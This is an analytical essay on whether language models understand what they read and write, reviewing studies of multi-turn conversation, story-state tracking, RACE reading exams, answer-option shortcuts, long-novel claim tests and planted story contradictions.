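People in a conversation build up common ground, the information that each can assume the other has. They add to it a little at a time and ask when something is missing. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then gives at most one more fact per message.

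Suppose the user mentions the melting last. A model that answers too early might divide 60 by 20 and say three hours. When the user adds that eight snowballs melt every hour, the gain drops to 12 an hour and the model has to change its answer to five hours. The model has to combine the facts to reach the final answer, but it could give a friendly reply to each message without doing so.

Laban and colleagues gave 600 such instructions to 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran every case ten times. The six tasks included programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. When the pieces came over several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once, even though a model could try an answer after any message and the conversation ended as soon as it was right. When all the pieces came in a single message,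 the models kept 95% of their original scores. Splitting the instructions had therefore lost little information, and the models could combine the facts when they received them together.

The ten runs also separate what a model can do from how reliably it does it. A model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) were only 16% worse in conversation, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points for the same instruction. So the models could often solve a problem in conversation on one attempt and fail on another. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they had no usable record of the facts, though it fits the view that the record is fragile. Nobody tested people in the same conversations, and a person who had said "three hours" might also be slow to give up that answer.

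The models did worse in conversation partly because they tended to answer before they had enough information and then rely on those answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 in conversation. A final message that repeated every fact raised its conversation score only to 76.6.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found losses that varied greatly with the model and the task. They then replayed 2,973 conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The final scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. But single replies sometimes mattered a lot. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64% improved when the researchers replaced one particular reply and let the model continue from there. Because a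 rerun may improve by luck, they also replayed some of one model's conversations unedited, and the edited ones did better.

Training can also reduce this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold back while information was missing, then answer as they would have if given the complete instruction at once. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. However, a model could learn to hold back without learning what is missing, for instance by always waiting a few messages. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a set of 423 conversations that can detect this. The set marks the message at which the user has given enough information. In about a fifth of the original collection, that message came early, so a model can't succeed just by waiting.

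Similar losses appear in less artificial conversations, but their cause is harder to identify. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on first questions to 59.0 on follow-ups, though the follow-ups may be harder to answer. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. According to that paper, its scoring may exaggerate the loss because the judge doesn't see some of the evidence from earlier requests. *TurnWise* (2026) avoids part of the problem by comparing a model's answers in conversation with its own answers to single requests, and GPT-5 Chat still did worse in conversation.

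### A ledger of established facts

In an interactive story, a player types what a character does and a model narrates what happens. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 100 such stories from film synopses. Each begins with a ledger of facts, such as where people are and what they have. Each time the narrator replies, a second model checks the reply for conflicts with the ledger, then updates the ledger. If Mara moves her key to the drawer, the checker adds the new place and marks the old one as no longer true. A third model plays the character and tries to break the story in plausible ways, such as claiming to have picked up a key that is still in a locked room.

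The game ends when the player reaches all the story's goals, when the first conflict is confirmed, or after 100 turns, whichever comes first. A narrator can fail by contradicting a fact, ignoring what the player did, or breaking a rule of the plot, for example by revealing the villain too soon.

| Narrator | Average turns before the game ended | Games with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% |
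| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% |

In a typical contradiction, a character is on a bridge and then, with no explanation, in a doorway. The prose can be good throughout, so a reader enjoying the story might not notice. The checker seems fairly reliable, because experts who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o-mini's results disputed only four of the contradictions.

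Only 42% of GPT-5.2's games were still going after 20 turns, but a single bad reply ends a game. If the risk were the same at every turn, a narrator that avoided conflict with the ledger in 95.8% of its replies would produce this result (0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42). A narrator with no record of the scene would probably not last that long, although many replies mention nothing that could conflict with the ledger.

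Ma and colleagues also tried a cooperative player with GPT-4o-mini as narrator. The share of games with a contradicted fact fell only from 60% to 56%, but the cooperative games lasted twice as long. Contradictions were more than twice as frequent with a hostile player, at about one every 37 turns compared with one every 82. The researchers conclude that hostile players make the task harder but aren't the only reason it is hard. In another comparison, GPT-4o-mini with a special memory system broke far fewer plot rules but contradicted facts just as often.

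They suggest that models fail both because they lack an explicit mechanism for tracking the state of the story and because they tend to give way to the player. The transcripts alone can't separate these explanations. If a player insists that they took the key yesterday and the narrator agrees, the narrator may have lost track of the key, or it may have kept track and agreed anyway.

### What a hostile examiner adds

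Someone who thinks models understand could accept all this and say the remedy is a better conversation. A partner who chooses each new problem after reading the last reply can learn much more than one who makes small talk. Block's table of stored replies would still pass, but nobody can build it.

Almost any friendly answer suits "How was your weekend?", so a good answer is barely evidence that a system represents the conversation rather than continuing patterns. An examiner could instead tell the model about Mara, the key and the blue box, and then talk about something else for a while. The examiner then says that Tom has shaken the box and heard a rattle, and asks whether it could be the key. Next, the examiner corrects the story by saying that Mara gave Tom a different box and the blue one is still on her desk, and asks where Tom should look if he needs the key. Each question has few right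 answers, and they depend on facts from different parts of the conversation. If the model seems to have a habit, such as always saying that boxes are empty, the next question can test for it. As with story endings, a few right answers to such questions are better evidence of understanding than many merely suitable replies.

A longer conversation isn't enough on its own. Tripling the time in Jones and Bergen's experiment didn't help judges to find the person, though it gave them time to ask harder questions. Jones and Bergen suggest trying experts, conversations of an hour or more, and judges who can practise and earn rewards. Examiners also have to avoid giving the help that people normally give in conversation. For example, "So the box must be empty?" contains its own answer, so a model that tends to agree will get it right.

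The same tendency to agree makes wrong answers harder to interpret. If the examiner insists that the key was in the box all along and the model agrees, the examiner can then ask a neutral question, such as "In the first version of the story, where did Mara last put the key?" A model that answers "in the drawer" could still recover the fact and had only deferred to the examiner.

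## What do reading comprehension tests reveal that generated text does not?

A model asked to finish the story about Mara's key can write a good ending without mentioning what is in the box. Tom might lift the lid and frown, or notice a smell of cedar. These endings fit whether the key is now in the drawer or never left the box. If only one ending in five mentions the contents, the other four provide no evidence about whether the model kept track of them, however well they read.

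In a reading comprehension test, the examiner can ask, "What is in the box when Tom opens it?" The examiner chooses which fact the answer must depend on and decides what counts as right before seeing any answers. Someone who judges a finished ending has more freedom to interpret it. If the model writes that Tom found a key, a generous reader may suppose that Mara owned two. The examiner can also ask about things that a storyteller has no reason to mention, such as whether Tom knows about the drawer.

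But a question contains clues to its answer. Asking what is in the box shows that the contents matter, and a list of options (a key, a coin, a letter, nothing) limits the possible answers to four. Only the key appears in the story, so a model might pick it for that reason alone, or it might pick "nothing" because questions about boxes are often trick questions. A test is useful to the extent that shortcuts like these lead to wrong answers.

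### GPT-3's English exams

Lake and Murphy suggested that GPT-3 might continue a passage without fully understanding it. Their evidence came largely from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese middle-school and high-school students. English teachers wrote the questions. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 scored 47% on the high-school exams and 58% on the middle-school ones, while the best systems scored about 90% and 93%.

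Those systems had been trained on RACE, whereas GPT-3 was given only a few solved questions in its prompt. Lake and Murphy mention the difference but don't consider how much of the gap it might explain. RACE's training set contains 87,866 questions, according to *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Training on them may improve a model's reading comprehension, but the model may also learn how teachers write wrong options.

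| System | Trained on RACE? | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | yes | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | no | 58.1% | 46.8% |
| Best system in 2020 | yes | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| Gopher (2021) | no | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | no | 86.8% | 82.3% |

GPT-1 had about 1/1,500 as many parameters as GPT-3, but it scored higher on both sets of exams after training on exam questions. Few people would conclude from this that it understood English better. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which lists GPT-1's scores, also tracks a model with 551 million parameters through its training. The base model scored 25%, no better than guessing. After further training on example answers and on which answers are preferable, it scored about 62%. The gain may come partly from better reading and partly from learning what a multiple-choice question requires.

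Students' exam techniques can also raise a model's score. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies* (2018) raised GPT-1's overall score from 58.7% to 63.8%, partly by highlighting the words in each passage that were relevant to the question.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, raises similar doubts about the best systems. It reports that one system with only 223 million parameters scored 90.5% on the high-school exams, not far below the estimated human ceiling of 94.2%. The paper leaves open whether such systems read better or "take advantage of statistics" in the test.

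GPT-3's score also depends on how OpenAI's researchers asked the questions. They didn't show GPT-3 the four options side by side. They calculated how probable each option was as a continuation, and corrected for phrases that are probable anywhere:

score of an option = P(option | passage and question) / P(option | "Answer:")

DeepMind's researchers listed the options and had Gopher choose a letter. When they tried a method like OpenAI's, their smaller models did better but Gopher did worse. GPT-3 might therefore have scored differently if the options had been listed, though the published figures don't show by how much. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, says that GPT-3's RACE scores are not comparable with those of DeepMind's models because of this difference in method.

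GPT-3's scores also depended on the test. CoQA consists of conversations about short passages, and the model writes its own answers. GPT-3 came within three points of the human baseline on it, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). On a test that requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage, GPT-3 scored 36.5, while the best system scored 89.1. Lake and Murphy's summary, that GPT-3 did not do particularly well at reading comprehension, fits most but not all of these results.

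### What happened when the scores rose?

Chinchilla had fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-3 and no special training on RACE, yet it closed most of the gap within two years. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a score of 88% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was well behind the best models of its time. Models do at least as well on other exams. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered every question correctly in the languages section of Brazil's 2024 university entrance exam. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (2025), o1 and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on standardized reading tests, on which people averaged between 82% and 90%.

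Nobody can now use low exam scores to argue that fluent models read badly, because a later model scored 88%. Anyone who counted GPT-3's 47% against it should count the later model's score in its favour or explain that score in some other way. GPT-3's low score is also weaker evidence of poor reading than it first appeared, because it may partly reflect lack of practice and an awkward format.

Lake and Murphy's main argument still stands because it never depended on the scores. However, they also gave the example of a model that wrote well but apparently had poor reading comprehension, and current models don't show that gap on ordinary exams. A defender of their view now has to show that the exams are easier to pass than they look, and there is a good deal of evidence that they are.

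### Answering without reading

Story Cloze, a test from 2016, was designed to test whether a system understands a story. Each item has four sentences of a story and two possible endings, one sensible and one not. People get nearly all of them right. In 2017 Roy Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, using features such as length and word choice. It chose the right ending 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The people who wrote the endings had evidently used a different style for the wrong ones.

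Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton found similar problems in several reading tests in 2018. One was bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built mostly from short artificial stories about people walking between rooms and carrying things. On 14 of the tasks, a model given the story but not the question still got more than half of the answers right. In another test, each item had 20 sentences from a children's book, and models did about as well with only the last sentence as with all 20.

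RACE has such weaknesses too, and *Scaling Language Models* prints two examples. One passage says that dolphins are very friendly towards man and continues, "They often follow ships." The question is in what way dolphins are friendly to man. The right option is that same sentence, so a model can find it by matching words. Another passage reports that teenage smoking is down, and the question is what happened to the number of teenage smokers. The right option, "dropped", doesn't appear in the passage, so a model can't find it by matching words. But anyone who knows that smoking has declined in America could choose it without reading the passage.

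With the passages removed, gpt-oss-120b still got 50% of the RACE questions right in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. A model that knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). To estimate how much the passages helped, one can compare the gain with the room that was left for improvement:

(accuracy with passage − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76

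With the passages, the model correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, assuming they never caused it to miss one it would have got right. It therefore relied on reading for many of its answers, though for fewer than the 88% it got right. Some of the 50% it scored without the passages may also come from memorized answers, since RACE has been public since 2017.

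Students can partly answer some kinds of question without reading carefully. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) therefore leaves out two of the five kinds in RACE, those about summarising a passage and those about world knowledge. It keeps questions about details, the whole story and people's attitudes. The published exams don't label the kinds, so the researchers had to sort the questions by hand.

Answer options give away information even without a question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gives reasoning models only the options and lets them use any strategy. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in tests, does the same, but also has the model guess the missing question and uses a second prompt to check the guess against the original. From "increased slowly", "dropped", "didn't change" and "increased quickly", a model could work out that the question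 is about a trend. This takes some intelligence, so success without the question isn't always a crude trick, but the model can do it without having read anything about smoking.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* makes elimination harder by putting the options for four questions into one pool of 16. On RACE, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 88% to 76%, and the share of groups in which it got all four answers right fell from 63% to 40%. Pooling also revealed a difference between models, since the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored almost the same as the larger one with the usual four options but fell to 68%. People would presumably also find 16 options harder than four, so the lower scores don't show that the models had been cheating before.

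### Changing the words and changing the facts

A model that represents the content of a text should give the same answer when only the wording changes, and a different answer when the relevant fact changes. Lake and Murphy's test with animals checked whether answers stayed the same when the wording changed, but it tested general knowledge rather than comprehension of a passage.

Of the 31 animals, GPT-2 classified 26 correctly in the singular and 24 in the plural, and its two answers disagreed for 11. It follows that GPT-2 got both forms right for 20 animals, got only one form right for ten, and gave two different wrong answers for one. Twenty out of 31 is 65%, which is what one would expect if getting one form right had no bearing on getting the other right (26/31 × 24/31 ≈ 0.65). A model that represented squirrels as mammals should have given matching answers much more often, although 31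 animals is a small sample.

BERT, an earlier model that fills in missing words, was even less consistent. Its two answers disagreed for more than half of the animals. For example, it classed "squirrels" as mammals but "a squirrel" as a bird. To complete "Sharks are fish but dolphins are", it ranked "mammals" above the other classes, but it switched to "birds" when the researchers replaced "but" with "and". Consistent answers don't prove knowledge either, since BERT classed both "butterflies" and "a butterfly" as birds.

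In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested reading comprehension systems by adding a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but didn't answer it. In Mara's story, the added sentence could say that Tom's brother found a ring in a green box. That wouldn't change anything about the blue box, so the answer should stay the same. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 out of 100. Those systems predate today's models, but the experiment showed that a system could score well on the original passages and still be misled by an irrelevant sentence.

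*Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) tests how models answer questions about a text after its facts are changed. Suppose a text T supports the answer A to a question, and an altered text T′ does not. The paper calls a model semantically faithful if it answers A after reading T but not after reading T′. The model should also give the same answer to two questions that are equivalent given the text.

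In one test story, a white kitten called Cotton lives in a barn, and one sentence says that she "wasn't alone in her little home". When asked whether Cotton lived alone, the model XLNet correctly answered no, and it gave the same answer after the researchers deleted that sentence. The six models they tested (two sizes each of XLNet, BERT and a relative of BERT) kept their original answers in about half of such cases. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the text to contradict the original answer, for example by adding that Cotton was not white, and accuracy fell by about 20%.

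A model that keeps its old answer after a contradiction gives better evidence of poor reading than one that keeps it after a deletion. After a deletion, the text no longer settles the question, but the old answer may still be a sensible guess. Horses slept in the barn, so a reader who had to choose might also say that Cotton had company. After a contradiction, the text supports a new answer, so a model that gives the old one has failed to take account of the change.

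When researchers deleted the relevant text from a story, the models still gave about 50% of their original answers. Training on altered stories reduced this to 6% but didn't improve how the models handled contradictions. They had apparently learned to notice missing information without getting much better at using the information they had. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, did very well on questions about which object has which property, such as whether a car is red when the text describes a blue car in front of a red house. It still did poorly when the researchers deleted or contradicted the relevant text.

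Newer models vary greatly in how often they answer questions that have no right answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* removed two of the four right answers from each group of RACE questions and let models decline to answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 21% of the questions that had no right answer, and the Qwen models answered at least 90%. A student who has taken hundreds of exams might also assume that every question has a right answer, so a high rate may reflect exam habits as much as poor reading.

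### True and false claims about new novels

A model may also have seen the test before. OpenAI's researchers suspected this for one test of GPT-3's common sense and marked the score with an asterisk. The risk is especially high with famous novels, because the training text is likely to contain summaries and essays as well as the books. Changing the names in a novel doesn't help much. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) report in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that GPT-4 Turbo recognised well-known novels in a test that did this, and could identify which names were new.

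The NoCha test uses 67 books, 63 of which came out in 2023 or 2024. People who had read a book wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed in a single point. One pair on the NoCha website is about the novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't identify the kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her skills, and in the false one she uses those skills to identify it. The model receives the whole book, on average about 127,000 tokens, and judges one claim at a time.

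A model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. If it answers "true" to everything, it gets half of the claims right and none of the pairs. Guessing gets 25% of the pairs right. If a model is right about 75% of single claims and its errors are independent, it gets about 56% of the pairs right (0.75² ≈ 0.56).

GPT-4o did best, with 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%, though the models were tested on different sets of books depending on the length of their context windows. All the models with downloadable weights scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, because a model that favors one answer can do worse than chance on pairs. Readers who checked 152 single claims agreed with the answer key on 97.4% of them. If their errors are independent, that corresponds to about 95% of pairs, far above any model's score.

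GPT-4 Turbo always found a single sentence inserted into a text of 128,000 tokens, but it got only 40.2% of the NoCha pairs right. Karpinska and colleagues sorted a sample of the pairs by the evidence they required. Models averaged 59.8% on pairs that required only one or two sentences and 41.6% on pairs that required the whole book, which made up almost half of the sample. The models did worst on books set in elaborate invented worlds, where general knowledge helps least.

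In another experiment, GPT-4o received only excerpts that a search program had picked for sharing words with the claim. With 50 excerpts, never more than 39% of a book, it got 51.0% of the pairs right, compared with 58.2% on the same books with the full text. It could therefore get much of its score from excerpts, without following the plot from beginning to end. Models also often gave wrong explanations for correct judgments. For example, a model might correctly reject a claim about Nusis because it had confused her with another character.

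These results describe models from the first half of 2024, and models have become much better at using long texts since then. The test's design is less dated than the scores because the researchers can replace old books with new ones and keep most of the claims private so that developers can't train on them. They added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*.

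### Was Molly kissed?

An examiner can use very simple texts instead of long ones, so that mistakes are hard to excuse. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) used items such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. They asked seven models 40 questions, three times with no limit on answer length and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. They also asked 400 people the same questions.

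As a group, the models did no better than guessing. ChatGPT-4 got 83% right, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%, and the rest were at or below chance. Falcon, the most consistent model, gave the same answer all three times to only 83% of the questions. People were more accurate and more consistent. Some of the models' errors are hard to defend. Given a text saying that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Gemini answered that it was impossible to tell whether Franck had been read to, partly because what John was reading was unknown. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models "lack a real understanding of language".

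The answer key is disputable. In one item, Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly, and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is "no", but nothing in the text rules out that someone kissed her. Half of the 40 questions have "no" as the expected answer, and both published samples of these questions rely on assuming that anything the text doesn't mention didn't happen. A model that answered every "yes" question correctly and answered "The text doesn't say" to the rest would score 50% under strict marking, the same as guessing.

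Caution probably explains some of the models' errors but not most of them. When models could answer at any length, Dentella and colleagues accepted replies that contained no clear error, even if they didn't directly give the expected answer, so many cautious replies should have counted as correct. The models also did better when they had to answer in one word, which leaves no room for caution.

The comparison with people has another weakness. Dentella and colleagues argue that even the best model was worse than the best people, because 51 of the 400 participants made no mistakes and ChatGPT-4 made some. But each participant gave 60 answers and ChatGPT-4 gave 240, so the model had four times as many chances to make a mistake. It is unsurprising that the other 349 participants made mistakes, since Ferreira and Patson describe students who misread sentences as plain as "the dog was bitten by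 the man".

These results also fall well short of showing that models as a class don't understand language. ChatGPT-4 scored far above Bard, although both were neural networks trained mainly to predict text, so whatever caused Bard's mistakes doesn't affect all such systems equally. Dentella and colleagues tested the models between December 2023 and February 2024, and developers have long since replaced those systems. Still, the study asked each question several times and asked people the same questions, which are good practices that many larger tests neglect.

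### What makes a score informative?

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly on a test of 200 stories like Mara's. The examiner can ask the same questions without the stories. If the model still gets 50% right, a correct answer on the original test is weaker evidence than it seemed that the model tracks the story. For example, if a model that tracks the key answers correctly with probability 0.9 and one that ignores the story does so with probability 0.5, each right answer multiplies the odds of tracking by only 1.8.

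Pairs of stories that differ only in where the key ends up are a better test. A model that ignores the story and always gives its most probable answer never gets both right. NoCha's pairs are less strict, because they change the claim and keep the same book. A model that hadn't read the book could still get a pair right if the true claim sounded more plausible than the false one.

The examiner should also ask each question in several wordings, add sentences that don't affect the answer, write the stories after the model's training has ended, and keep them private. Some stories should leave the answer open, and the instructions should accept "cannot be determined" as an answer. People should take the same test and be able to look back at the text, as the model can.

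A model could pass all of this using a rule that none of the pairs tested. It might also work out where the key is only when asked. That would take a semantic representation in the weak sense, at least while the model was answering, but the model might not use the same fact when writing its own ending. Questions about stories that a model has written can check this more directly. No score on a written test shows a semantic representation in the strong sense.

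A model may fail a test because of how its answer is scored. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a RACE question and a short note about its passage, and asked how many of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. The scoring software compared the probabilities of these five numbers as the first token of the reply. But on 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the RACE question before making its forecast. The five numbers together typically had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and the software still computed a forecast from them.

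Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance, ranking a question the reader got right above one the reader got wrong 49% of the time. The figure rose to 62% when Guo and colleagues began the models' reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so the models had some relevant information that the first method missed. In other studies, question format also affects how well models seem to keep track of objects.

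Lake and Murphy's animal test has a milder form of the same problem. For the prompt "Dolphins are", BERT correctly gave "mammals" a higher probability (0.0024) than "fish" (0.0014) or "birds" (0.0003), but the three together total less than half of one percent. When the order of such small probabilities changes with the wording, the change may reflect confusion about dolphins, or only that the model gave other kinds of continuation a higher probability.

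## Do models understand the stories they write themselves?

An examiner who needs a text that no model has processed before can have the model write one. For example, the model might write a story in which Mara moves a key from a box to a drawer. The examiner then asks where the key is, and the model should be able to answer that it is in the drawer.

Peter West and colleagues tried this kind of test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). People nearly always need a basic understanding of a subject before they can produce expert work in it. Models learn directly to reproduce expert text, and West and colleagues suspected that a model might understand its own output less well than an equally good human writer would. For a task t, let g measure how well someone generates and u how well they do on a test of understanding. The hypothesis is

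if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. This is a claim about a gap. A model that correctly answers 80% of the questions about its own story fits the hypothesis if an equally good human writer would answer 95%, and such a model would still have understood a good deal.

### Choosing answers and answering questions

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, a model does a task twice, once by writing an answer and once by choosing one from a list. In interrogative evaluation, it answers questions about something it has written.

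The selective test covered 13 collections of language tasks, including summaries, dialogues and the RACE exams. On ten of them, at least one of the two models wrote better answers than people but was worse at choosing the correct answer, and on seven this was true of both. The test favored people, though, because each human choice was the majority verdict of three workers who had done well in a qualifying round. If each worker is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

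GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the wrong options came from other articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle mistakes. People did well on both. Random guessing among the five options would average 20%, so something probably drew GPT-4 to the wrong summaries. The researchers had made these by swapping up to two names or similar details in the article and having GPT-4 summarise the result, whereas people had written the right ones. Elsewhere in the study, workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because they were longer and more elegant. GPT-4 may have favoured its own style in the same way. It would still have failed to use the facts in the article, but not necessarily because it couldn't tell the summaries apart.

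In the interrogative test, a model might write an article to fit a given summary and then have to pick the summary that fitted its article. Both models made frequent errors, and people made fewer when they answered the same questions about the models' texts. The researchers didn't question people about texts those people had written themselves. They assumed people would answer almost perfectly, which seems reasonable for a few paragraphs written a minute earlier.

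They also questioned GPT-4 by hand about a two-paragraph story in which three friends, Bob, Allen and Chris, build a house. In the story, the friends decide to build "after years of saving money and sketching designs", and Bob then sketches a two-storey country house. When the researchers asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered once. They count this as an error because Bob had sketched designs for years. But the story attributes those earlier designs to all three friends and describes only one sketch of this house, so a careful reader might give the same answer. GPT-4 did worse when asked whether the very first sketch showed two storeys. It said yes, although the story never describes that sketch.

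GPT-4 also said that the friends probably spent their last break sitting on the raw framework. The story says that they sat there during their breaks, but by the last one the house was nearly finished, and the walls and roof would have covered the framework. In Kintsch's terms, GPT-4 answered from the textbase and missed what followed from the situation. The researchers selected simple questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so these examples don't show how often such errors occurred.

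However, when a task had strict requirements, GPT-4 was often better at judging whether a text met them than at writing one that did. For example, it had trouble writing a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" as its third, seventh and tenth words. Stories rarely have such strict requirements. Many continuations are acceptable, so writing one is easier than answering a question with a single right answer.

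*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related gap, between stating a concept and applying it. A model may correctly answer what the paper calls keystone questions, which would normally show that a person has grasped a concept, but then misapply the concept. The paper concludes that researchers should re-examine widely trusted benchmarks.

People also misapply concepts they can define. A student may define irony correctly and then call rain on a wedding day ironic. One misapplication therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a person, and a fair test has to compare how often each goes wrong and in which cases. Comprehension is also probably a matter of degree, since a model that applies a concept correctly nine times out of ten has learned a lot about it. Contradiction, which any recent model can define, is a useful concept to test in stories.

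### Finding a planted contradiction

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted contradictions in short stories that people had written, including fairy tales, myths and historical fiction. Their method works as follows:

1. A model divides a story into three acts and lists facts that the first act establishes.
2. It selects a fact of moderate importance and rewrites the story as if that fact were false.
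3. A program joins the original first act to the second and third acts of the rewritten story.
4. A model checks that the result contradicts itself, and at least three people then read it. The story stays in the collection only if most of them agree.

In one story, refugees walk along a road in the rain on a late October afternoon. Later in the story, they plod through morning mist under blooming branches.

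The collection has 414 stories averaging about 730 words, half flawed and half original. The task is to decide whether a story contradicts itself, so answering "no" every time scores 50%. Nine English students were right 76% of the time on a sample of 50 stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 76%, o1 about 70% and GPT-4o 64%, while most of the other models scored below 60%. Giving o1 more time to reason did not help.

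The students and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the same score in different ways. The students found about two thirds of the flaws, and 84% of their reports were right. Claude found more of the flaws, 83%, but only 73% of its reports were right. Models sometimes mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted the characters still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. The students mostly overlooked details, as one would expect if people read only as carefully as the task seems to require, and a reader who misses a contradiction can still understand the story quite well.

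Longer stories were harder. On 200 fairy tales averaging 2,700 words, the best model, o1, scored 61%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. Ahuja and colleagues report no human score for these tales, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to models. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before.

### Counting errors with a faulty detector

Ahuja and colleagues then had models retell the 207 original tales in modern settings. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check by the same model, to look for contradictions in the originals and the retellings. It flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. The rates for the other models' retellings fell between those of Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

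The detector makes mistakes of its own. On the test collection it found 63% of the flawed stories, about 130 of 207, and 81% of the stories it flagged really were flawed. It must therefore have raised about 30 false alarms among the 207 sound stories, a rate of 15%. If it makes mistakes at the same rates on retellings, then

share flagged = 0.63 × share flawed + 0.15 × (1 − share flawed)

Solving this for the share of stories that are really flawed gives 25% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings and 79% for GPT-4o-mini's. It gives roughly zero for the originals, almost by definition, because the false-alarm rate comes from them. On these assumptions, the detector's mistakes make the difference between human and machine stories look smaller than it is.

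The assumptions may well be wrong. On the longer fairy tales, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 31%, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of text. Modern retellings may cause other false alarms. One example that the researchers count as an error is a horse that talks to its owner in a modern setting without anyone reacting, which is odd, but some novelists do it on purpose. Some alarms on the original tales also seemed correct to human readers, who checked 37 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and agreed with eight.

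The summaries contained clearer mistakes. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, its brothers wake it, and it chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon went straight from sleep to the chase. The model may still have represented the dragon as awake and failed to include that in the summary.

### Nine thousand words with few contradictions

In March 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, published a test called ConStory-Bench, with 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, reads each story and picks out passages that might conflict. It then compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction it reports. The researchers write that models "often fail to maintain consistency throughout". Their results for individual models look rather better than that:

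| Model | Average words | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

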